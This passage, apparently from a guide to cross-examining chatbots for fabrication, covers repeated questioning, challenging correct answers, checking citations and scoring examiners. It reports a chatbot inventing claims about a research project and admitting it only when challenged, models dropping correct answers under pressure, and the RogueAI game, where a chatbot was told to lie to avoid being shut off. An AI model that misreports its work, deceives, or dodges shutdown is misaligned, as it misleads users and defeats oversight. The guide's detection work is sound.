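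These models are long out of date, and the experiments are mainly of historical interest. Agrawal and colleagues also concede that looking up a title in a publication index is more accurate than asking a model about it. Repeated questioning is most useful for deciding which claims to look up first, and for claims that no index covers.

#### A worked example

Suppose that the lawyer asks five fresh conversations which court decided *Harlan*, what the company sold, and whether the buyer or the seller won. These are invented replies:

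| Run | Court | Goods | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eighth Circuit | Irrigation pump | Buyer |
| 2 | Eighth Circuit | Seed corn | Seller |
| 3 | Eighth Circuit | Grain dryer | Buyer |
| 4 | Eighth Circuit | Cattle feed | Buyer |
| 5 | Eighth Circuit | Hay baler | Seller |

The lawyer compares the five runs in pairs, ten in all, and counts how many pairs agree on each point. No pair agrees on the goods, which is strong evidence of fabrication because a court would have recorded what the parties were fighting over. Four pairs agree on the winner, but this proves little, since picking the winner by coin toss would produce five agreeing pairs on average.

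All ten pairs agree on the court, but the court is also invented. The Eighth Circuit covers several farming states in the Midwest, so it is a natural guess for a company called Brightwater Farm Supply, just as Hillier and Lieberman were natural guesses for a book on operations research. The lawyer should give weight only to agreement on details that the name does not suggest.

A real case makes a useful control. In *Hanson v. Johnson*, the Minnesota decision about a tenant's corn, the tenant showed the landlord his share in a double crib and a single crib. If the chatbot mentioned the two cribs in all five runs, that would be good evidence that it had learned the facts of the case. Answering "corn" every time would prove little, because corn is a fair guess for a Minnesota farm.

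### Errors that repeat

Later research has concentrated on errors that models repeat when asked the same question again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. They used trivia and school science questions and tested nine open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On the science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but no fewer of the repeated errors, and in some cases slightly more.

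The usual consistency check was almost useless against these repeated errors. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 when they repeated. A score below 0.5 means the check rated wrong answers as more reliable than right ones. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore be harder to catch by asking again. Tan and colleagues did not test the largest commercial systems, so it is uncertain how far this applies to them.

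In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 open models the same multiple-choice questions in different formats, for example with the options reordered. On a set of medical questions, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the models they examined gave different answers to more than half of the questions depending on the format. On TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, the errors were mostly stable. This suggests that repeating a question is more likely to expose a guess about a medical detail than a myth that the model learned from many sources.

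One example concerns a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B changed its choice of drug when the order of the options changed. Meta's instruction-trained version of the model chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy. An examiner who relied on repeating the question would distrust the first model and might trust the second. Correct answers can also change with the format. Across the two question sets, the models answered 25% to 30% of questions correctly in a single format, but only 15% to 20% consistently correctly.

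Asking a different model is a better check on errors that a model repeats. *SAC3* (2023) had already proposed this, along with rephrasing the question, because a model can give the same wrong answer again. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. The lawyer could therefore ask a chatbot from another developer the hearsay question. If the two chatbots disagree, at least one is wrong, and the lawyer knows which ruling to examine. Even if they agree, they may share a mistake that is common in writing about hearsay.

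### Consequences that must hold

Even when a chatbot repeats an error, the error may conflict with its other answers. The lawyer can check by asking what follows from the ruling: "If the sister can't repeat what she heard, how could any witness prove a spoken contract?" Courts do enforce some spoken contracts, and someone has to be able to say what the words were. A good reply points out the conflict and corrects the ruling.

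This question can mislead because the chatbot may rely on the separate rule for an opposing party's own words, so the contract should be between two people outside the lawsuit. Before asking, the interrogator should always check that the consequence follows and write down the expected answer. Otherwise, a persuasive reply can make an inconsistent answer look acceptable.

Villa and colleagues tried to automate this kind of cross-examination. Their program extracts simple statements from a question and from the model's explanation, combines them into a yes-or-no question, and records the answer that would be consistent. In one example, one guest at a charity dinner donates items for an auction and another hands out flyers. When the researchers asked who was giving, the older model Flan-UL2 explained that the first guest was giving items, then chose the second guest. The program's follow-up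 question was whether donating items implies giving them. Answering "yes" would be consistent with the explanation but not with the final choice.

The best version of the program produced a clear question that could expose a contradiction, with the correct expected answer, in 45% of attempts, compared with at most 38% for a language model working without the program. The best version failed to produce a question and an expected answer in 30% of attempts. The test used only 20 starting questions and measured the quality of the follow-ups, not how many contradictions they uncovered. Newer models would probably write better follow-ups, but an expert should still check that each expected answer follows.

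An interrogator can also ask about neighbouring facts, which someone who knows a subject would be likely to know too. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, built a score from such facts. They asked a model a target question and about eight related ones many times, then calculated

$$S = p \times \left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m\right)^{1/m}$$

where *p* is the share of correct answers to the target question and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for its *m* neighbours. A model that always gets the target right but gets four neighbours right 90%, 90%, 50% and 10% of the time scores about 0.45. One that knows all four neighbours scores 1, although the target question alone would not distinguish the two models.

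The researchers then put misleading context in front of questions that the models had always answered correctly. When another speaker in the conversation pushed Qwen3 towards a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the facts with the highest scores and 28.8 points on those with the lowest. Qwen3 therefore kept its correct answer more often when it also knew the neighbouring facts, but knowing them did not reliably prevent errors.

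### Objecting to a correct answer

The interrogator can test this firmness by disputing something the chatbot got right. In the question about the watch, the aunt's words "I give you this" are not hearsay, because they made the handover a gift. Suppose the chatbot says so and the lawyer replies, "I don't think that's right. She said it outside court, so it must be hearsay." In a good answer, the chatbot keeps its ruling and explains why words spoken outside court are not always hearsay.

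A chatbot that gives way may still know the answer. Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that Qwen3 had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers agreed on him. The pressure came from simulated speakers and documents, not from a user's objection, so the figure does not measure how often a chatbot would give way to the lawyer.

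An objection that includes evidence tests something slightly different. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested models with fabricated evidence for false claims. After three rounds of the hardest version of the test, the models' accuracy had fallen by between 44% and 82% of its starting value. The researchers also collected 800 cases in which GPT-5 recognised a claim as false but misjudged it after seeing the evidence. Changing one's mind in response to evidence is often reasonable, and a person might believe a good forgery too. To measure deference, the lawyer should object without offering new evidence.

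As with false premises, asking again in a fresh conversation helps to show whether the chatbot was deferring to the questioner or didn't know the answer. If its answers vary from one conversation to the next, its first answer was probably a guess.

The interrogator should object to both right and wrong answers in the same words, because a chatbot that withdraws everything will appear to correct its mistakes if only its wrong answers are challenged. The sensitivity measure d′, also used for human raters, shows how well the chatbot distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones. A chatbot that withdraws 80% of its wrong answers and 50% of its right ones has a d′ of 0.84. If it withdrew only 10% of its right answers, its d′ would be 2.1.

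A model's admission that it made something up is also weak evidence, because the model may only be agreeing with the objection. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, made three unsupported claims about the design of a research project, in the same tone as it presented accurate tables of results. The paper's author noticed inconsistencies and challenged them, and the model eventually admitted that it had made the claims up. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why it matters what a model does before such an admission. The model had first checked the source documents, which gave its admission some basis. If it had said "You're right, I made that up" immediately after the objection, it might have just been agreeing again.

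### When the system has instructions to deceive

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game in which members of the public interrogated two chatbots at an Italian science festival. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and played suspects in a fictional case, such as the misuse of an email account. One was told to answer truthfully, and the other was allowed to lie. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions before deciding which to shut off.

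Players picked the deceiver in 235 of 415 completed sessions (56.6%), only a little better than guessing. Asking more questions did not reliably help, and neither did asking both chatbots nearly the same thing. Players who made a direct accusation were right in 50.6% of sessions, compared with 60.2% for those who did not. An accusation gives the chatbot a chance to deny it convincingly, but it did not necessarily cause the error, since players may have already settled on the wrong chatbot before accusing it.

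The deceptive chatbot hedged in 30% of its replies, compared with 17% for the truthful one, and asked the player questions three times as often. Its answers were slightly shorter. A simple statistical model using these differences identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of sessions, and choosing the chatbot that wrote fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the players, because the model had learned from hundreds of other sessions labeled with the correct answers, but the players evidently made little use of these clues.

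These clues may not help an examiner detect ordinary fabrication. The deceiver had the facts of the case and a reason to hide them, because it was instructed to avoid being shut off. A chatbot that invents a court decision usually has no correct version to hide, so it has no particular reason to dodge the question. Fable 5's invented claims sounded just like its accurate ones. In ordinary use, hedging may even be a good sign, because it can reflect real uncertainty.

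The players also had fewer options than an expert would. They could not question the same suspect again in a fresh conversation, and because the case was fictional, they had no outside records to check. The lawyer can ask the question in five fresh conversations and then search for *Harlan v. Brightwater* in a law library.

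## Checking citations and quoted sources

A federal appeals decision is one of the easier sources to check. The citation gives a volume and a page, so a lawyer can open that volume and see whether a case such as *Harlan v. Brightwater Farm Supply* is there. Articles take more work, and an article that exists may still not support the claim it is cited for.

To check a citation fully, an interrogator determines five things in order: whether the work exists, whether the author, title, year and venue belong together, whether the identifier leads to the work, whether the cited passage exists, and whether the passage supports the claim. The first three steps catch reference failures, in which the source does not exist or its details are wrong. The last two catch content failures, in which a real source does not say what the chatbot cites it for.

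### The five checks on two citations

Suppose a chatbot writes that heating a metamaterial (a material whose engineered structure gives it unusual properties) reverses the direction in which vibrations run along its edge. It quotes a sentence saying so from "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials," names two authors who work in the field, and gives the journal *Physical Review B*, the year 2021, a page number and a DOI. The article does not exist. Fan and colleagues made up the title for their short questions about invented items, and the other details are invented too.

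The second citation, from the same researchers' examples, is real but misused. It gives "Wei et al., 2024" as the source for the claim that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, covers diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge."

To check whether a work exists, the examiner searches for its exact title in quotation marks, on the web and in scholarly indexes such as Crossref and Google Scholar. The metamaterials title may now produce a result because Fan and colleagues' paper lists it as nonexistent, so the examiner has to open whatever the search finds. The SimpleQA citation has no title, so the examiner searches for "SimpleQA" and finds *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*.

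Next, the examiner compares the author, title, year and venue with the publisher's record. The two metamaterials researchers are real, but neither lists this article among their publications, and a different article begins on the stated page of the journal. Chatbots often attach real names to invented titles, so recognising an author is weak evidence that a paper exists. "Wei et al., 2024" fits two factuality papers from different groups, one on short answers and one on long ones, each with a first author called J. Wei. The chatbot named SimpleQA, so it meant the paper on short answers, and the details it gave are correct.

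The third check is to follow the identifier. The SimpleQA paper's identifier leads to the paper, while the invented DOI leads nowhere or to an unrelated article. An examiner who finds an unrelated article should still search for the title, because people and chatbots also attach wrong identifiers to real works.

The examiner then looks for the passage in the full text, because search results often show only a few lines of a page and can leave out a table or footnote that settles the matter. There is no metamaterials article to open, so the examiner searches for the quoted sentence by itself, in case the chatbot took it from a real article and named the wrong source. The SimpleQA claim contains no quotation, so the examiner looks for the part of the paper that explains which questions qualified and finds the requirement that "reference answers should not change over time."

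Finally, the examiner divides the claim into parts and compares each with the passage. The SimpleQA paper supports the part about diverse topics but contradicts the part about time-sensitive knowledge, so this is a content failure. The metamaterials claim is not supported by its source, but it could still be true. The examiner should look for other evidence and record whether the claim is true separately from the state of its citation.

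### When a search finds nothing

Many real works are missing from the large indexes. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 111 million references from scientific papers. The first search matched 95.1% of them by title. Removing non-academic sources and correcting titles that the software had misread reduced the unmatched share from 4.9% to 1.54%, so more than two-thirds of the first failures had an innocent explanation.

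Some of the remaining references were also real. A fairly stable share of references already went unmatched before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the researchers traced this to formatting problems and to works that the main databases do not index. Those databases are especially likely to miss non-English works, small journals and news articles. Title searches cannot work in fields where references customarily omit the title.

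An examiner who cannot find a cited source should write "not found" and then look for evidence that the citation was invented, such as a different article on the stated page or a volume that the journal never published. The supposed author can often settle the matter, so the examiner can write to ask whether the work is theirs. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* who wrote to the scholar Sarah S. Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work.

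The opposite mistake is to accept a work because a database lists it. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that they could not link to any real publication. Their method accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so it would also accept an invented reference that had spread to several papers. An examiner should mark a work as found only after seeing the work itself or its page on the publisher's site.

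### Reference failures and content failures

HALLUHARD, Fan and colleagues' test built from long conversations, scores the two kinds of failure separately. It has 250 opening questions on each of law, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. After each of the chatbot's first two answers, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation contains three answers. The instructions require the chatbot to cite a source for each factual claim.

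An automatic judge extracts claims from the answers and searches for their sources in up to five rounds. It reads web pages and PDFs in full where it can, then decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A reference with the wrong year fails, and a source must support the whole claim to count as support. The judge does not count abstentions as hallucinations, nor claims it could not check because a page would not load. In the programming questions, where chatbots seldom cite sources, the judge looks for software packages and functions that do not exist.

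For the three subjects with citations, the researchers sampled 100 opening questions each and judged up to five claims per answer, or as many as 1,500 claims per subject for each model. These are the results for the research questions:

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
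| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

The first two columns overlap because a source that does not exist cannot support a claim. Subtracting reference failures from the last column gives the share of claims whose reference was correct but did not support them. Search cut this share from about 45% to 23% for Opus but barely changed it for GPT-5.2, from 47% to 46%. With search, GPT-5.2 cited real papers far more often but still misreported many of them.

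Fan and colleagues suggest that models could not open PDFs linked in their search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. They also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedias more often than GPT, which cited research papers more often. Claude's lower rate may therefore partly reflect its choice of easier-to-read sources. A specialist might prefer the research paper, so an examiner comparing two chatbots should record what kind of source each one cites.

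To test the automatic judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers on research questions. This took around ten hours, or about an hour per answer, because they had to understand each paper to tell whether it supported a claim. The experts in the *MedHalu* study had far less time per answer. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content judgements. The automatic judge matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content, so the content figures in the table are less certain. The sample was also small, with ten answers from one subject.

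Chatbots sometimes repeat wrong references later in a conversation. Models repeated between 3.7% (DeepSeek's reasoning model) and 20.5% (GPT-5.2 without reasoning) of the incorrect references from their first answers to research questions. Opus 4.5 repeated 3.9% (10 of 256). Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which would help explain why hallucination rates rose with each turn in the three subjects with citations. To measure how many different references a chatbot invents, an examiner should count each one once and tally repeats separately.

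### What invented references look like

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, had ten small and mid-sized models list papers on 101 topics without web search, and collected 69,557 citations. A program compared each with records in three databases and gave it a score out of 100:

$$\text{score} = 60T + 20A + 20Y$$

T is the similarity of the titles (the number of words they share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two), A is the overlap between the authors' surnames, and Y is the agreement of the years. Each runs from 0 to 1. A score of 80 or more counted as a confirmed match, and anything lower counted as hallucinated.

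By this rule, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. But the rule rejects many real papers. If a chatbot gave the correct authors and year for the SimpleQA paper but shortened its title to "Measuring short-form factuality," the titles would share three words out of seven, and the citation would score about 66 and count as hallucinated. Of the citations that failed, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. When another model searched the web for 75 of these, it classified 71 as real. With a passing score of 65, the rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%, which is probably closer to the share of works that do not exist. These rates are still inexact, because 8 of 75 citations that scored below 65 were also real.

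The overall rates may also overstate how well the models recall references. Under the stricter rule, models failed on 74.1% of citations when asked for recent papers and 55.0% when asked for seminal ones, but on about 42% of all citations. The overall rate is probably lower because some prompts gave the model a list of real papers and asked it to choose five.

Naser also concludes that models fabricate references only when someone asks for references, because they produced none in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not request any. Those prompts included an instruction not to cite papers, so the result shows that the models followed it. It is weak evidence of what they would do if the prompt did not mention citations.

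Agreement between models was a good sign that a reference was real. Only 16.5% of titles cited by a single model had a confirmed match, compared with 87.4% of those cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by three or more. Repeating the request to one model also helped. Citations that appeared in at least two of three runs were confirmed 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared once. Asking a model follow-up questions about its own references works for the same reason, which is that inventions tend to vary. The comparison between models overstates the gain if it included the prompts that supplied lists of real papers, since models choosing from the same list will often agree. Agreement also favours famous papers, so this filter would reject a niche article that only one model knows, although it may be what a specialist wants.

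The hallucinated citations had fewer authors on average (1.81, against 2.07 for confirmed ones), rarely used "et al." (5% against 22%), and had slightly more recent dates. None of these features is much use alone. The best, the date, scored 0.62 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

A program that combined 27 such features, without looking anything up, scored 0.876. On models whose citations it had not seen in training, it averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. It classified 79% of citations correctly, compared with 58% if it had called every citation real. It was trained on labels that count a shortened title as a hallucination, so it may partly be detecting careless citation. The program can help an examiner decide which references to look up first, but it cannot show that any of them is invented.

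A famous author's name is not good evidence that a citation is real. Zhao and colleagues found that when hallucinated references in published papers named real researchers, those researchers had on average 68.8% more publications than the people cited in comparable real references.

### Invented references in published research

Published biomedical papers show that fabricated references can get past specialists who haven't been told to expect them. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit of such papers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), his team verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and papers from early 2026 (up to the seventh week)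 had a rate of one in 277. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 verified references were invented, and all 18 suited its narrow topic and named real urologists.

Zhao and colleagues estimated that four collections of papers gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone. They had data up to August and assumed that the trend continued to the end of the year. Their figures for August 2025 are:

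| Collection | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

PubMed Central, where Topaz's team also worked, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the monthly number, so preprints do not explain the difference between the two totals. The period covered does not explain it either, because the *Lancet* total is far smaller despite covering more than three years, including all of 2025. Rates from about the same time also differ. At the end of 2025, Topaz's team was finding 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly one in 7,700 references, given about 39 verified references per paper.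 Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is one in 370, about twenty times as high.

Most of this gap probably comes from how each team chose and counted references. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) explains that Topaz's team verified only references with a PubMed identifier, which left out 28.5 million of the 125.6 million in its collection. A nonexistent article has no PubMed identifier of its own, so it could enter the audit only if a person or software had attached another article's identifier to it. The references left out are therefore the most likely to be invented.

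Topaz's team also judged references one at a time and filtered out doubtful cases. About 91% of those it called fabricated really were, but it did not measure how many fabrications it missed. Zhao and colleagues measure how far the share of unmatched references has risen above its level before ChatGPT and attribute the increase to language models, without deciding whether any particular reference is invented. Their estimate includes references without identifiers, but it would also be inflated by any other change that made references harder to match, such as more citations of works outside the indexes. The increase was larger in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, which supports their attribution. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum. The larger estimate is less certain but probably closer to the real scale.

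Moderators and reviewers removed only a minority of these references. Manuscripts that arXiv moderators rejected before posting had about 4.5 times the hallucination rate of those they accepted, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references still got through. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Journals in the top tenth by impact did better and those in the bottom tenth did worse, but results did not improve steadily with impact in between.

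Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI app he was using to polish a paper had inserted a fake citation, which passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. He said he was "mortified" because he had studied AI for 15 years.

#### The NeurIPS papers

NeurIPS is among the most prestigious AI conferences, so its reviewers know that chatbots invent references. The company that sells the GPTZero detector scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025, according to *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, counts 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers, each of which had passed three to five expert reviewers. The company had an interest in finding many, but its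 staff checked every citation that the software flagged. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, a prominent co-author of one of the affected papers, publicly apologised, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*.

The 53 papers are about 1.1% of those scanned. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026) reports that in a second audit, Topaz's team found about one-tenth that rate in computer science and AI, or about 11 in 10,000. The difference may be partly because NeurIPS authors use chatbots more than most and the audit included papers from as early as 2023. But the audit also checked only references with a DOI, while GPTZero had no such limit, which is another reason to think that audits based on identifiers miss many fabricated references.

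Reviewers mainly judge the research and may never have looked these references up, so their failure does not show that experts cannot recognise an invented reference. Without a checklist, few of the NASA experts set out to check citations either. Organisers of an examination should therefore assign someone specifically to check references and give them enough time to do it.

A spot check is a poor substitute for checking every reference. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. Software can run the first three checks on all 40, so the specialists can spend their time reading the sources.

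## Scoring the examination

Two chatbots that each fabricate 12 of 150 claims can get very different scores, depending on what the organisers count. Suppose each chatbot holds ten conversations of three answers, with five claims in every answer. The first chatbot's fabrications are in two answers in each of three conversations, while the second's are in twelve answers spread over all ten conversations.

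| What the organisers count | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claims | 12 of 150 (8%) | 12 of 150 (8%) |
| Answers with a fabrication | 6 of 30 (20%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Conversations with a fabrication | 3 of 10 (30%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

The rate per claim suits a lawyer who will check everything and wants to know how much will need correcting. The man with the tractor acted on a whole answer, so he needed the rate per answer. The conversation is the natural unit for a viva, because each question depends on the last reply.

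Published rates sometimes mix these units. Fan and colleagues counted individual claims in law, medicine and research, but whole answers in programming, because a function that the chatbot defined itself can look nonexistent to a checker who sees only the line that uses it. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had error rates of 29.6% on research and 29.0% on programming, but its research answers were almost certainly less reliable than its programming ones. If 29.6% of claims are wrong and the errors fall independently, about 83% of answers with five claims will contain at least one error. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower. The test's overall figure of about 30% averages the two kinds of rate.

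Organisers also have to decide what counts as one claim. "The Eighth Circuit decided *Harlan* in 1991" could be one false claim or three (the case, the court and the year). A chatbot can lower the share of its claims that are false by making fewer, less informative claims. Fan and colleagues tried to limit this by judging a fixed number of randomly chosen claims from each answer.

### Scoring the examiner

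A fabrication rate is only as reliable as the person who marked the claims. To score that person, the organisers need claims they have already established as true or false, and they have to keep the answer key hidden from the marker.

Suppose they prepare 100 claims, of which 30 are false. An expert flags 24 of the false claims and 7 of the 70 true ones. A layperson flags 12 and 14. Converting their detection and false-alarm rates to positions on the bell curve (z) and subtracting gives each person's sensitivity, d′:

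$$d'_{\text{expert}} = z(0.80) - z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 \approx 2.1$$

$$d'_{\text{layperson}} = z(0.40) - z(0.20) = -0.25 + 0.84 \approx 0.6$$

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 24/30 = 80% | 7/70 = 10% | 2.1 | 24 of 31 |
| Layperson | 12/30 = 40% | 14/70 = 20% | 0.6 | 12 of 26 |

The layperson flagged almost as many claims as the expert, but more than half of those flags were on true claims. A second number, the criterion, measures how reluctant a person is to flag anything:

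$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{detection rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

The response criterion (c) is 0.2 for the expert and 0.5 for the layperson, so the layperson is more reluctant to flag claims. Telling the layperson to flag more claims would raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but leave sensitivity (d′) about the same.

With only 30 false claims, an expert who catches 24 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%. If the expert catches all 30, z becomes infinite and the formula breaks down. The usual remedy is to add half a claim to the number flagged and one to the total, which turns 30 out of 30 into 30.5 out of 31. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applied a correction of this type when it measured how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. Its participants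 could also answer "not sure", and the calculation left those answers out. Examiners should also be able to answer "not sure", as long as the organisers report how often they do.

The easiest way to get false claims is to plant them. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5. They changed 34 of its scores by at least two points, then dropped eight because the experts had no clear consensus or because nobody could have spotted the error from the video alone. Twelve raters with teaching experience said how far they agreed with each score. They knew the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. Given one planted score and one sound score, they would have agreed less with the planted one about 77% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 1. Judging a video differs from checking a fact, but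 the errors were large and the raters were experienced, so organisers should measure their experts' sensitivity instead of assuming a figure like 2.1.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a chatbot makes. A safer test mixes fabrications the chatbot produced, which someone has already exposed by looking them up, with claims it made that passed the same check.

### When fabrications are rare

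Suppose the same expert now reads 1,000 claims from a better chatbot, and only 2% of them are false. The expert catches 16 of the 20 false claims and, at the same false-alarm rate, flags 98 of the 980 true ones. Only 16 of the 114 flags are right, or 14%, compared with 77% in the first set. The expert is as skilled as before, but there are now far more true claims to be wrong about. If *p* is the share of claims that are false, *H* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

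$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{Hp}{Hp + F(1-p)}$$

Organisers who reported the flags as fabrications would give this chatbot a rate of 11.4%, nearly six times the true one. They can correct for this if they know *H* and *F*. With *q* for the share of claims flagged,

$$p = \frac{q - F}{H - F} = \frac{0.114 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.02$$

When fabrications are rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the expert's false-alarm rate were really 9%, the same 114 flags would imply a fabrication rate of 3.4%, and if it were 11%, they would imply 0.6%. A trial with 70 true claims is too small to distinguish a 9% false-alarm rate from an 11% one. Looking up all 114 flagged claims is better. That would confirm 16 fabrications, and dividing by the detection rate of 80% gives an estimate of 20 in total.

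The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare, and they may not. *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking photo IDs, found that making fake IDs rarer had no reliable effect on d′ but shifted the criterion, so people accepted cards more readily. An expert who has read 200 sound claims in a row may also stop expecting a false one, and would then raise fewer false alarms but miss more fabrications. The trial set should therefore contain about as many errors as the organisers expect in the examination.

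### What a clean result proves

An examiner who checks 60 randomly drawn claims and finds no fabrication has not shown that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 60 sound claims in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The highest rate that would still produce such a run one time in 20 is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three: if none of *n* patients has the side effect, and *n* is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 3/*n*. For 60 clean claims the upper limit is 5%, and the examiner needs 300 to lower it to 1%.

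This limit applies only if the examiner would have recognised every fabrication. An examiner who catches 80% of them can rule out only rates above about 6%. The claims also have to be independent. Sixty claims from six answers about hearsay are closer to six independent claims than to sixty, because a chatbot that invents a case will usually invent several facts about it. Taking one claim from each of 60 answers gives much better evidence, but only about the kinds of question that the organisers asked.

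### Blinding and a human control

Organisers should hide the source of each answer from raters, partly because physicians marked GPT-3's answers more harshly when they knew the source. They should also hide which chatbot wrote each answer, the other raters' decisions, and any automatic checker's verdict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), for example, two clinicians each received the same 50 answers, with the models' names and all machine verdicts removed.

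The person who writes the answer key also needs to be blinded. The teachers in *EduPanel* scored the videos once alone and once after reading the AI's comments, and their average distance from the correct scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the researcher who set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments, so the teachers may have become more accurate, or they and the researcher may have moved towards the same opinion. Dong and colleagues therefore used the teachers' unaided scores when they tested the AI itself.

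As a control, a human expert should answer the same questions under the same conditions, and the raters should mark these answers without knowing whose they are. If a practising lawyer wrote 1,000 claims with no fabrications, the expert rater with the 10% false-alarm rate would still flag 100 of them. The chatbot's 114 flags look much less alarming compared with those 100.

### Abstentions and serious errors

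A penalty for wrong answers can move a chatbot that abstains ahead of one that guesses, so the size of the penalty matters. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *k* points and an abstention scores zero, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

or 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. Organisers should choose the penalty by asking how sure an adviser ought to be before speaking, and tell the chatbot what it is. Choosing it after seeing the answers would let them pick the winner.

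No single score can replace separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Some abstentions are worse than others, because a lawyer would forgive a chatbot for not knowing an obscure Minnesota case from 1924, but not for declining to define hearsay. A fabrication rate per claim leaves out all abstentions, since "I can't confirm that" contains no claim to check. A chatbot that answered one question correctly and declined the other 99 would have a fabrication rate of zero.

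Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A wrong page number wastes a few minutes, while a wrong ruling can leave someone without a witness. Some organisers therefore give serious errors more weight, but the ranking can then depend on the weights. For example, one chatbot might make 12 minor errors while another makes three minor errors and one serious one. The first does worse if a serious error counts as five minor ones (12 to 8), but the second does worse if it counts as ten (13 to 12).

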